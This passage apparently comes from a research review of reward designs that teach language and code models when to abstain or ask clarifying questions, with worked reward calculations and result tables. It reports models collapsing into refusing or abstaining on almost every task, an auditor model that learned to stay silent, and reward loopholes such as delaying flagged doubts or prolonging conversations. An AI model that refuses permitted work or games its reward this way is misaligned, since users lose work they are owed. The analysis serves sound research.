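| | Prompt only | 52.7% | 99.6% | 89.1% |
| | Four payoffs alone | 52.7% | 99.4% | 90.3% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | Before training | 21.1% | 100% | 97.5% |
| | Prompt only | 65.8% | 98.8% | 94.0% |
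| | Four payoffs alone | 63.6% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

Training with the four payoffs alone is the most direct test of a two-sided reward. It roughly tripled abstention on underspecified problems and lowered accuracy on complete ones by about 1.5 points. The prompt without training produced about as much abstention but lowered accuracy by roughly three points. The reward therefore had only a small advantage over a good prompt in this experiment.

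Judge-Then-Solve greatly increased abstention on DeepSeek and modestly increased it on Qwen, but it also made both models decline more problems that were complete. If a right answer and a needed abstention count equally, DeepSeek does better with Judge-Then-Solve than with the four payoffs alone when more than about 9% of tasks are underspecified. For Qwen, the threshold is about 23%. The method adds several things at once, so these results don't establish how much the written judgment contributed. Each configuration had only one training run.

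The two-sided reward did not harm performance on hard, fully specified problems. After training with the four payoffs alone, the share of 450 competition problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 86.4% to 86.9% for Qwen and from 76.7% to 77.8% for DeepSeek.

### Rewarding the model for stopping early

Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar pattern in other reasoning models, which typically mentioned missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept reasoning at length. They also compared six reasoning models with versions trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained, which suggests that training for reasoning worsens the tendency to guess.

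Their SURE reward charges for reasoning after the first mention of a gap. For a response with $n$ sentences of reasoning, the first of which to mention missing information is sentence $k$, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}.$$

Here $\text{acc}$ is 1 if the model answers correctly or abstains when needed, and 0 otherwise. A judge model identifies $k$. If the judge finds no mention of missing information, the last term is 0.

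Suppose a model first mentions a gap in sentence 5 of its reasoning about an underspecified problem. It earns a reward of 0.92 if it abstains at sentence 6, 0.63 if it abstains after 20 sentences, and 0.13 if it guesses after 20. A model that guesses without mentioning the gap earns 0.5. A model could also raise its reward by delaying the first mention, but in training the reasoning mostly became shorter while the first mention stayed in place or moved earlier.

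SURE also lowers the reward if the reasoning mentions missing information when the problem is complete. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 if the reasoning never does so, but only 0.63 if it does so in sentence 5 of 20 and then resolves the doubt.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on a mixture of questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable. They compared SURE with two other rewards, $\text{acc}$ alone and $\text{acc}$ minus a penalty for total length. The abstention and accuracy figures in the table are for the three smaller models on AbstentionBench, excluding subjective questions and questions with false premises. The lengths are averages over all four models.

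| Reward | Unanswerable: abstained | Answerable: right | Reasoning tokens, unanswerable | Reasoning tokens, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69% | 72% | 1,261 | 1,055 |
| Correctness only | 85% | 69% | 1,170 | 1,068 |
| Correctness and total length | 84% | 64% | 243 | 275 |
| SURE | 77% | 72% | 591 | 689 |

Across all tests, SURE shortened reasoning by 44% and reduced accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points. The abstract gives the average gain in abstention as 14.7%, while the results section gives it as 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points.

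Rewarding correctness alone increased abstention on these questions more than SURE did, although the paper's title is about efficient reasoning improving abstention. SURE shortened the reasoning, with less loss of accuracy than a simple length penalty. In a separate test, a Qwen model trained with SURE still abstained on 18% of answerable questions.

### Ranking questions above conditional answers and guesses

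When a model can only answer or abstain, it can't earn anything for partial help. Tong and colleagues use a problem in which Olivia attempts all ten questions in a contest and scores 29. In the original version, a right answer gains 5 points and a wrong one loses 2, so she got seven right. The altered version leaves out both point values.

A model could ask for the two numbers, which earns 1. It could also give a conditional answer, which earns 0.6. If right answers gain $p$ points and wrong ones lose $q$, Olivia got

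$$\frac{29 + 10q}{p+q}$$

questions right. Saying only that the problem lacks information earns 0.3. Answering "seven, assuming 5 points gained and 2 lost" earns −0.3, and answering "seven" without mentioning the assumption earns −1. The silent guess loses 1 even though it matches the original answer, so the model can't profit from a lucky guess.

Tong and colleagues rank the question first because it is the most direct way to get the missing information. A conditional answer preserves useful work and shows the user which quantity is unknown, but the user still has to supply it. Plain abstention is safe but less informative. A stated assumption is better than a silent guess because the user can see what the model invented.

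To make underspecified problems, the researchers had a language model map the steps of each solution, choose a condition that the answer depended on, and remove or alter it. A filter model then checked that the new problem had no definite answer. The filter was right on 93% of the 556 problems that experts had also labelled. The method produced 120,000 training problems.

About 30% of the training problems in the main experiments were underspecified. Tong and colleagues compared ACA-RL with two other rewards, one that rewarded only right answers on complete problems and one that also accepted "I don't know" on underspecified problems. All runs used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to estimate how good a response is, instead of comparing responses within a group.

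They scored responses to 274 new underspecified problems by mapping the five behaviours to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. In the table, the first number is this score and the second is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Model | Right answers only | Also rewards "I don't know" | ACA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.7, 93.9% | 48.7, 88.0% | 51.7, 91.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3, 94.8% | 49.4, 89.7% | 57.2, 90.6% |
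| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2, 84.2% | 51.3, 83.3% | 53.6, 81.4% |

For the Qwen models, the first column is direct evidence that rewarding only right answers encourages guessing. Reinforcement learning on complete problems reduced the 8B model's score on underspecified problems from 22.8 to 8.7, and the 14B model's from 29.2 to 5.3. The Llama model started at 3.3, so its score had little room to fall.

Ranking the responses produces a modest gain. A model that abstained on every underspecified problem would score 50, and ACA-RL scores just above that on two of the three models. On Qwen3-8B, it scores 3 points higher than training with the "I don't know" reward, which is equivalent to turning about one abstention in 17 into a question. Abstention appeared quickly during training, and conditional answers and questions later replaced some of it. The scoring also uses the same five categories as the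 reward, so it favors a model trained on that ranking.

A shorter experiment on 10,000 problems varied the share of underspecified ones.

| Underspecified share | Score on underspecified problems | GSM8K | AIME 2024 (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

Increasing the share from 30% to 50% lowered accuracy by 8 points on both kinds of complete problem. This fits the earlier break-even calculation for a whole training set, but the match is only suggestive because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish needless questions from wrong answers.

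How the training problems were made also mattered. With the same amount of data, training on problems made by TreeCut, a simpler deletion method, gave a score of only 15.4, compared with 51.7 for Tong and colleagues' own data. Their test problems came from the same generator as their training data, which favors their method, but training on a third dataset still gave 47.4. A model can evidently learn to spot one kind of gap without learning to spot others.

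### Paying for each question in a conversation

The rewards described so far score a single response. In *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026), the model can question a simulated user, who reveals only what it asks about. The benchmark, AskBench, uses ordinary questions with known answers, but with important details removed or blurred. For example, a medical question might originally describe a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, while the altered version mentions only "a patient" with chest pain. Each question has a rubric, which is a checklist of the missing details.

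To train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, Zhao and colleagues designed a reward based on the rubric. A judge model assigns the reward at each turn.

| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the rubric | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them | 1 |
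| Last | Answers correctly | 1 |
| Last | Answers incorrectly | −1 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2 |

Unlike a single reward for asking, this reward subtracts 0.8 for an irrelevant question, even when the task is underspecified, and 2 if the model keeps asking until the conversation ends. The rubric also provides a training signal when the final answer is wrong, because the model still gets some reward for asking about the right details.

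Every training question is missing something or contains an added misleading claim, so the model never practises on questions it should answer immediately. Penalising an irrelevant question is not the same as penalising a question about a complete task. If training adds up the rewards from each turn, it could also encourage the model to prolong the conversation, because asking about four details over four turns would earn 3.2, while asking about all four in one turn would earn 1.

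Zhao and colleagues include measures that could reveal these problems. They count conversations in which the model asks a question after the user has supplied every missing detail. They also use IN3, a separate benchmark that contains clear tasks, to measure how often the model answers without asking. They report consistent improvements in accuracy, rubric coverage and efficiency, including on subjects outside the training data.

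The same paper extends the idea to false premises. Here the question keeps all the original information but adds a confidently stated error, such as an incorrect step in a calculation. The rubric lists the errors the model must correct. This setup is closer to a user misdescribing how a program works than to one leaving out a requirement.

### Why a small payment made search agents refuse everything

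In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent, which answers a question by running several Wikipedia searches and reading the results. The questions required facts from several articles. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and a refusal earned a reward $r$ that could be fixed or adjustable. This is confidence-based abstention, since the reward for refusing doesn't depend on whether the question has an answer.

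The model began reinforcement learning directly in one setting, and in the other it first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. The table shows results with fixed rewards, averaged over three sets of test questions.

| Payment for refusing | No supervised start: refused | No supervised start: right | Supervised start: refused | Supervised start: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 55.2% |
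| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 0.2 | 92.1% | 0% | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| 0.8 | Not tested | Not tested | 44.1% | 42.6% |

With a reward of 0.05 for refusing, the model should refuse only when its chance of being right is below 5%. Always refusing would give it 0.05 per question, about a tenth of what the model trained without this reward would get. The collapse into always refusing was therefore a training failure rather than a sensible response to the rewards, and GRPO's rescaling of small rewards can help explain it.

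Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to refusing being much easier than completing a search. A model that hasn't yet learned to search will fail most of its attempts, so a refusal often has the best reward in its group. Starting with supervised training gives the attempts a better chance of competing with refusals. Even so, higher rewards for refusing reduced the share of questions the model answered correctly.

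Their adaptive method, AWA-RL, sets a different payment for each question. They first estimate the probability $p$ that a model trained without abstention answers the question correctly, with a minimum of 0.05, and set the starting payment to

$$1 - p^{\gamma}.$$

The "courage" factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and lower values reduce the reward for refusing. For a question with $p = 0.3$, that reward is 0.70 at $\gamma = 1$ but only 0.21 at $\gamma = 0.2$. The average reward for answering is 0.3, so the model should refuse at $\gamma = 1$ and answer at $\gamma = 0.2$. At the lower value, answering is better whenever $p$ is above about 25%.

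The method then adjusts the reward for refusing by comparing how often the model refuses with an expected rate, which it calculates for each training batch from the estimated probabilities. If the model refuses more often than expected, the reward falls, reaching −1 if it refuses everything. If it refuses less often, the reward rises toward 1. For example, if the expected rate is 20% and the model refuses 60% of the time, the reward of 0.21 falls to about −0.39, which makes refusing worse than a wrong answer. The method averages the refusal rate over training steps to reduce the effect of random changes on the reward.

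With the supervised start and $\gamma = 0.2$, the model refused 19.2% of questions and got 52.9% right. A fixed reward of 0.2 produced more refusals and fewer right answers. Without a supervised start, the adaptive method avoided the collapse, with 24.6% refusals and 45.9% right answers. Like *TIAR*, though, it can't correct a group in which every response is a refusal, so it has to act before refusals become that common.

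Zhang and colleagues also tried mixing unanswerable questions into the training set instead of rewarding refusals on every question. The results depended heavily on the initial supervised training.

| Unanswerable share of training | No supervised start: refused | No supervised start: right | Supervised start: refused | Supervised start: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
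| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

Without the supervised start, training on 30% unanswerable questions was enough to make the model refuse more than half of the test questions. With it, the model almost never refused. Zhang and colleagues interpret the low refusal rate as overconfidence, but the test questions come from datasets with known answers, so a model that had learned to refuse only unanswerable questions would also rarely refuse them. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring the model's refusal rate on new unanswerable questions.

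If overconfidence is the right explanation, the supervised examples may have caused it. They consisted of successful searches, so the model may have started reinforcement learning with too few refusals to reinforce. By contrast, the supervised stages in *Abstain-R1* and Judge-Then-Solve included examples of both answering and abstaining.

### What should carry over to code

Some of these findings are more about the training process than about mathematics or search, so they should also apply to code. Without a penalty for needless abstention, a code model would probably ask too often. Training on a larger share of underspecified tasks should make it ask more, whether or not it gets better at recognising missing information. A supervised stage that includes good questions should help. The size of each effect could differ for code.

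The labels are harder to carry over to coding requests. *Abstain-R1* deliberately excludes vague requests and focuses on questions that are clear but lack necessary information. In the problem about $x^2 + y$, everyone can agree that the value of $y$ is missing. A request to "make the export faster" might omit a target speed, file format or memory limit, but an experienced developer might be able to make a useful improvement without any of these. Tong and colleagues also warn that their altered problems may not capture the messier ambiguity of real requests.

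The models may also have learned to recognise the way researchers alter problems. Tong and colleagues' test problems were hardest when the altered sentence was fluent and seemed complete. In one, a rule that originally covered every positive integer is limited to integers below 10, but the problem still requires using it on 11. Vague wording in a software request can hide a gap in the same way, as Pu and colleagues found when they replaced details with phrases such as "the file".

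The early judgments in Judge-Then-Solve are a poor fit for coding agents. A model can judge a word problem immediately because the problem contains all the information it will get, but an agent may need to read files and run code before it can tell whether anything is missing, as in Trinh and colleagues' database tasks. SURE could have a similar problem, because it penalizes continuing after the first mention of missing information. For a coding agent, the reward would have to allow searching the repository for the missing detail without a penalty.

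Conditional answers are also hard to transfer to code. For `incr_list`, the natural equivalent is a function that takes the increment as a second argument, `incr_list(l, n)`. A user might find this more useful than a question, but it would fail any test that calls the function with only a list. To reward such an answer fairly, the developer would need tests that allow for the extra argument, or a judge that can distinguish a useful general solution from one that avoids the decision.

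## Training experiments on code models

A small reward for abstaining can make a code model stop writing code, much as it made Zhang and colleagues' search agents refuse to search. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open code model, on about 3,600 short programming problems. The model could either write a Python program or output a marker to abstain. It earned 1 for a program that passed the tests, 0 for one that failed, and 0.1 for abstaining.

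By the end of training, the model abstained on 97.5% of its attempts at 200 validation problems and passed 1.5%. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, it abstained every time.

This was a poor policy even by the model's own reward. Always abstaining earns 0.1 per problem. Another model from the same study passed about 42% of the validation problems when the researchers forced it to answer every one, so always answering would earn roughly four times as much. Che and colleagues' proof of collapse doesn't cover this run, because the proof requires that answering everything earns less than abstaining. GRPO's rescaling of small rewards is a more likely cause.

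When abstaining earned 0, the model kept answering but didn't become more reliable. At the end of that run, 62.2% of its samples were programs that failed the tests, compared with 61.9% at the start of the study's main run, which used the same base model.

### Adding an auditor

In the main run, Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of the model together. One copy, the solver, writes a program or abstains. The other, the auditor, reads the problem and the program, then either stays silent or writes one assertion that a correct program would pass and this one would fail. For `incr_list`, the assertion might be `assert candidate([1, 2, 3]) == [2, 3, 4]`.

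Under the default rewards, the solver earns 1 for a correct program and 0.1 for abstaining. It loses 1 for a wrong program that the auditor catches, but earns 0.1 for one that the auditor misses. If the auditor catches half of the wrong programs, a wrong program earns −0.45 on average, and the solver should abstain when its chance of writing a correct program is below 38%. If the auditor catches none, a wrong program earns as much as an abstention, so the solver has no reason to abstain.

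With the default rewards fixed throughout training, the auditor stopped working. It lost reward for false alarms and invalid assertions but not for staying silent about a wrong program, and midway through training it was silent 99.7% of the time. At the end of training, 59.8% of the solver's sampled programs were still wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a controller that chose one of eight sets of rewards for each of 80 training rounds. In one set, abstaining earned 0.55. In another, the solver lost 0.55, instead of earning 0.1, for a wrong program that the auditor missed. After each round, the controller scored the pair on held-out problems, giving 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed error. It favored reward sets that had recently led to high scores but still tried the others.

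The share of wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The researchers also blocked the abstention marker, forcing the solver to answer, to check whether it was abstaining on the right problems. It failed on 86% of the problems it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all validation problems. These figures imply that it was skipping roughly a third of the problems, which avoided about 29 wrong programs per 100 problems and lost about 5 correct ones.

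On LiveCodeBench, wrong programs made up 56.8% of the solver's output, compared with 84% for a pair trained on fixed rewards of 0 and 1. But the solver passed fewer problems than that pair, and its overall score on the controller's scale was lower than the untrained model's. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the low score to frequent abstention and suggest that the solver's balance between answering and abstaining didn't suit the new problems. When they forced it to answer the problems it had skipped, however, it failed 99% of them, so abstaining lost it very few correct programs. The scale itself may be part of the explanation, because a caught error scores 0.5 and an abstention only 0.1. If the auditor catches more than 73% of errors, submitting a program that is sure to fail scores better on average than abstaining.

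It is less clear that the controller's choices caused the improvement. The controller used each reward set between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value were nearly equal, from 0.260 to 0.278. Averaged over the eight sets, abstaining earned about 0.17 and a missed error about 0.01, whereas both earned 0.1 under the default rewards. This difference alone would make abstaining more attractive. A run that switched between the same sets at random would help separate the two explanations.

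Each result comes from one training run with one random seed. All the problems were meant to be complete, so the solver learned to abstain when its confidence was low, not to notice missing information.

### Which missing facts matter

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter code model that only asks questions, on tasks that were missing information. A simulated user answers the questions, and a separate coding agent then attempts the fix using the issue and the answers.

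Before designing the reward, the researchers measured which kinds of missing information most reduce a coding agent's success. They started with 112 SWE-bench issues that human reviewers had rated as seriously underspecified, and sorted the gaps into six categories: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, steps to reproduce the problem, software versions and external references. They then had GPT-5 rewrite 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified three times each, with different categories removed. The coding agent solved 23.7% of a sample of 700 rewrites, compared with 43.8% of the full versions.

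To estimate the effect of each category of information, the researchers fitted statistical models that predict success from the categories present in an issue, then calculated Shapley values. A category's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that category is added to different combinations of the others. Error information had the highest average value, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. Expected behaviour had 0.057 and external references 0.036.

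The uncertainty ranges overlap, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat this ranking as indicative. They also argue that the information people omit most often isn't the information that matters most, but the paper is inconsistent. In the text, expected behaviour is the most common gap, missing from 65% of the underspecified issues, and error information is missing from 33%. The table reverses these figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most common gap and the most harmful one.

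### Which questions a user can answer

A question about an important gap doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 underspecified issues, each shortened from a full version. A judge model labeled a question answerable if only the full issue contained the answer, redundant if the shortened issue already contained it, and unanswerable if neither did.

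Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see, copy or run, such as an error trace, a Python version or a ten-line script that reproduces the bug. Unanswerable ones were more often about the program's internals, such as the order in which its middleware runs. The full issue is only a proxy for what the user knows, since a real user might know things they never wrote down, or might no longer have the error trace.

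### How CLARITI's reward works

CLARITI started from Qwen3-8B. Vijayvargiya and colleagues first trained it to imitate questions in 3,000 examples, then used GRPO on 1,000 other issues. The training issues came from different repositories than the test issues. Rewarding the agent's final success would have meant running it for up to 30 steps for every set of questions, which was too expensive. Instead, a judge model scores each set on four measures:

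- Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
- Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions in the set or recent questions about other issues.
- Answerability is the share that the full issue answers.
- Relevance is the average weight of the categories that the questions are about.

The final reward is the average of the four measures. If a set of questions scores below 0.5 on non-redundancy or diversity, the judge rejects it without applying the later measures. The judge checks these two first because a redundant question is easy to answer from the full issue and would otherwise inflate the answerability score.

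Suppose the model asks four distinct questions, one of them redundant and two answerable, with an average category weight of 0.8. The reward is

$$\frac{0.75 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.8}{4} \approx 0.76.$$

A single distinct, answerable question about the error would earn a reward of 1, even if the issue also omitted the expected output. The reward measures the quality of the questions the model asks, not whether they cover everything that is missing.

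The category weights are also uncertain. One table in the paper has weights proportional to the Shapley values, with 0.143 for reproduction steps and 0.105 for expected behaviour. Another reverses their order, with 0.42 for reproduction steps and 0.58 for expected behaviour. The relevance scores in the results are close to what the second set would produce.

### What CLARITI achieved

The table shows results on 250 underspecified issues. The coding agent was the same in every row, and only the source of the questions changed.

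| Source of questions | Issues resolved | Questions per issue | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| CLARITI with the full reward | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
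| Full issue, no questions | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI had about the same success rate as GPT-5, differing by three issues out of 250, and asked 41% fewer questions. Reinforcement learning contributed much more than imitation, raising the success rate from 24.2% to 36.8%.

CLARITI and GPT-5 asked different kinds of questions about a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool. The shortened issue described unexpected spaces in PDF output. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a reproducible example and the software versions, all of which the full issue could supply. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces in the intermediate file were explicit or came from the typesetting system's own spacing, which the user probably wouldn't know. Overall, 26% of CLARITI's questions were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

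The effect of the answerability reward is harder to explain. Without it, success fell by 12 percentage points, but the share of answerable questions fell by only 3 points. GPT-5 nano had a similar share and still resolved more issues, so the number of questions and their subjects must matter too. Some of the difference could also be chance, since each success rate has a standard error of about 3 points.

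Even with the full reward, nearly two thirds of CLARITI's questions were redundant or unanswerable. CLARITI also writes its questions from the issue alone, before the coding agent has opened the repository, so it cannot check whether the answer is already in the repository.

### Whether CLARITI's reward ever favors silence

The formulas don't define a reward for asking nothing. Three of them divide by the number of questions and the fourth averages over questions, so with no questions each becomes zero divided by zero. The training software must handle this case somehow, but the paper doesn't specify a value.

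CLARITI did refrain from asking questions about one issue in the Matplotlib plotting library, where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and GPT-5 nano only redundant ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest this is probably a side effect of penalizing poor questions, not a policy the model explicitly learned. The issue was also underspecified, so the lack of questions isn't evidence that CLARITI can distinguish fully specified tasks from underspecified ones.

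All the training issues had information removed, so the model never trained on complete ones. Even with complete issues, the reward might not have taught it to ask less. On a complete issue, a redundant question would fail the non-redundancy check and earn 0. But a distinct question about the program's internals, which neither version of the issue answers, would score 1 on both non-redundancy and diversity. Unless the answerability check rejected it, its final reward would be at least 0.5. The number of questions rose from 1.5 to 3.0 during reinforcement learning.

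### Scoring questions in HiL-Bench

*HiL-Bench*, from Trinh and colleagues, lets an agent ask questions while it works, one at a time, using a tool called `ask_human`. A language model compares each question with a hidden list of facts missing from the task. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns that fact. Otherwise, including when the question is a broad request for more detail, it returns "irrelevant question". A question that covers several missing facts gets only one of them. In a check against human labels, the language model recognised 91% of relevant questions.

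The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that are relevant) with recall (the share of gaps they resolve):

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which is low when either quantity is low.

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. They considered Ask-F1 too sparse a signal for reinforcement learning because it produces only one number at the end of a long run. So they gave the agent a reward of 0.3 immediately after each relevant question and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, they added a reward equal to the share of gaps the agent had resolved.

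Suppose a task has four gaps. The table compares four agents under the benchmark score and the training reward, both calculated from the formulas.

| Agent's questions | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, relevant | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 20, of which 4 resolve all the gaps | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 5, of which 4 resolve all the gaps | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 | 2.10 |

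Ask-F1 penalizes both the agent that asks too little and the one that sends 20 questions. The training reward also favors the careful agent by a wide margin, but it ranks 20 questions slightly above one good question, while Ask-F1 does the reverse. In this task, a new relevant question earns 0.55 in total and an irrelevant one loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward when the question has more than about a 15% chance of addressing a gap.

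This training reward doesn't depend on passing the tests, so an agent that asked the right four questions and wrote no code would get the full reward. Better questions should still lead to more working solutions, because agents almost never pass these tasks without the missing facts.

Trinh and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 120 repository tasks and another on 120 database tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. On new tasks of the kind used in training, precision, recall and the share of tasks solved within three attempts all improved. Ask-F1 also improved on the other kind, but by less. They interpret this transfer as evidence that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it couldn't resolve by itself.

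A simpler habit could produce much of the same transfer. Every task in both sets had several gaps, so a model could improve by learning that something is always missing and that specific questions work better than broad ones. A model with this habit would keep asking questions on fully specified tasks, so testing the trained models on such tasks would help distinguish these explanations. Ask-F1 can't score that test, because recall is undefined when a task has no gaps and precision is undefined when an agent correctly asks nothing.

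The choice of gaps also limits the result. Annotators rejected any gap with a conventional answer, such as three retries or port 8080, because an experienced developer could guess it. This makes the label more reliable, but training therefore included no small omissions that the model should fill in without asking. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same benchmark to commercial coding tools, without training them.

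### Charging for the user's effort

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* describes a method called PPP, which trains agents on both vague and precise prompts. Each training task had 12 copies of a vague prompt, each paired with a different user preference about communication, and one copy of the precise prompt. About 8% of the training prompts were precise.

The coding task was to find the functions in a repository that needed changing. The base model was Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model that could read the code and question a simulated user who had the precise prompt. The reward adds together a score for finding the right functions, a term for the user's effort and a term for following the user's preferences. The effort term depends on what each question requires of the user:

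| Question | Effort | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| The precise prompt contains the answer | Low | +0.05 once, if all questions are low-effort |
| The user thinks about it but doesn't know | Medium | −0.1 for each question |
| The user would have to read documentation or code | High | −0.5 for each question |

Suppose the vague prompt says that `incr_list` returns the wrong values, and the precise one adds that the function should increase each element by 1. A question about the right increment is low-effort, whereas one about which module calls the function is high-effort because the user would have to search the repository, which the agent could do itself.

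This is close to a two-sided reward, but the penalty doesn't depend on whether the task is fully specified. If the user has already stated the increment, asking for it again still counts as low-effort, so the effort term doesn't penalize the question. The agent loses reward only if it asks for something that isn't in the precise prompt, or if the question goes against the user's preferences.

The training formula weakens the penalties further by limiting each run's total reward to between 0 and 1. If an agent scores 0.6 for finding functions and asks one high-effort question, its total falls to 0.1. If it finds none of the right functions, its total is 0 with or without the question, so needless questions carry no penalty on tasks that the agent fails completely.

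### What PPP learned

During training, the agent went from asking at least one question on 50% of vague coding prompts to doing so on 100%, while it still rarely asked on precise prompts. This is the best evidence among these experiments that a code model can learn to ask selectively. The agent also learned to ask better questions. Medium-effort questions became more common at first and then declined, while high-effort ones remained rare.

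The table shows results on vague prompts for 488 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first score measures how closely the agent's list of functions matched the correct list. The second is the share of sessions that required little effort from the user. A session also fails the second measure if the agent asks nothing and gives a wrong answer, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake.

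| Training reward | Function-finding score | Low-effort sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7% |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5% |
| Task success and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% |
| Task success and effort | 55.5 | 87.2% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% |

The effort term greatly increased the share of low-effort sessions, but the agent found functions just as well when rewarded only for task success. The term therefore mainly benefited the user.

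Asking also didn't fully make up for vague prompts. Without interaction, the function-finding score was 64.5 on precise prompts and 44.1 on vague ones. The paper's introduction presents these two scores as the gain from interaction, but the trained agent scored 56.3 on vague prompts when it could ask questions.

The skill transferred to a harder task, in which the agent had to write fixes for vague repository issues that passed the tests. On 100 of these issues, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. On the original, precise issues, it fell from 55.8% to about 53%. Needless questions could have caused this drop, but so could training the agent to find functions instead of fixing them.

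The researchers also ran a study in which 33 people with programming experience worked with three agents on 100 tasks. Each session began with a short message to the agent. The PPP agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other two agents, GPT-5 and the untrained base model. Participants said the number of questions was about right in 79% of the PPP sessions. They gave the PPP agent an average rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the base model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The PPP agent improved on the base model mainly in communication, since the two had almost equal success rates of 71% and 70%. GPT-5 succeeded in 85% of its sessions.

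Some participants complained that the PPP agent asked too many questions or generic ones, and that it got stuck in a loop when they couldn't supply a detail. It also asked more high-effort questions than the other agents, although these were rare in training. The simulated user's estimates of effort evidently didn't fully match real people's. Because every session began with a short message, the study doesn't measure how often the agent would interrupt a user who had written a complete request.

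### Which runs tested a two-sided reward

None of these four studies trained a code model on both fully specified and underspecified tasks with a penalty that depended on the kind of task.

| Study | Training tasks | Reward for a needed question | Penalty for a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | All meant to be complete | None, because the model can only answer or abstain | None; abstaining earns 0 or more |
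| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | All underspecified | Up to 1 for a good set of questions | Lower reward for redundant or unanswerable questions |
| Trinh and colleagues | All underspecified | 0.3, plus a share of the final reward | −0.1 for an irrelevant question |
| *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* | About 92% vague, 8% precise | Mostly indirect, through better task success | −0.1 or −0.5, depending on the user's effort |

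PPP comes closest to testing this reward, because it trained its agent on both complete and underspecified prompts, and the agent behaved differently on them. But it penalizes questions for the effort they cause, so the experiment can't establish what a penalty based on the prompt's completeness would do.

Developers could easily turn the *HiL-Bench* training run into a direct test of whether models can learn to ask only when a task is underspecified. Its tasks were made from complete ones, so they could add the original versions to the training set, where every question would lose 0.1. That penalty would probably be too small. Suppose each underspecified task has four gaps and 60% of the model's questions about it address one. A first question would then be worth asking whenever the chance that the task is underspecified is above about 26%. A penalty of 1 would raise that threshold to about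 108%, so the model would never ask. A penalty of 0.4 would put it at about 70%.

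## Other ways to get the behaviour: imitation, refusal training and added software

The *HiL-Bench* calculation showed that too high a penalty for asking stops a model from asking at all, while too low a penalty lets it ask about almost everything. Developers can avoid choosing a penalty by training the model on examples of good questions, or by adding software that checks for missing information. They can also learn from refusal training, which has shown that models taught to refuse harmful requests can start refusing harmless ones too. Each approach still needs some way to discourage needless questions.

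### Imitating good questions

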